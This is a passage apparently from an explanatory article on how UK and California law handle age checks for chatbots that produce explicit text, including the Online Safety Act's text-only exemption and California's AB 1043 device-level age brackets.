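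Britain's law has a larger gap for fiction. The Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, exempts text-only content from its rules on pornography. Those rules require strong age checks for a website with explicit pictures, but not for a chatbot that writes equally explicit prose. Other duties in the Act may still apply to a service where users share their characters.

California's rule depends on the operator knowing a user's age, which gives companies some reason not to ask. Another California law, AB 1043, should weaken that incentive. From 1 January 2027, it requires operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age bracket to apps that request it. A developer who receives the bracket counts as knowing the user's age range. However, the parent or other account holder enters the age and nobody has to verify it, so a child using a parent's tablet will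 still look like an adult.
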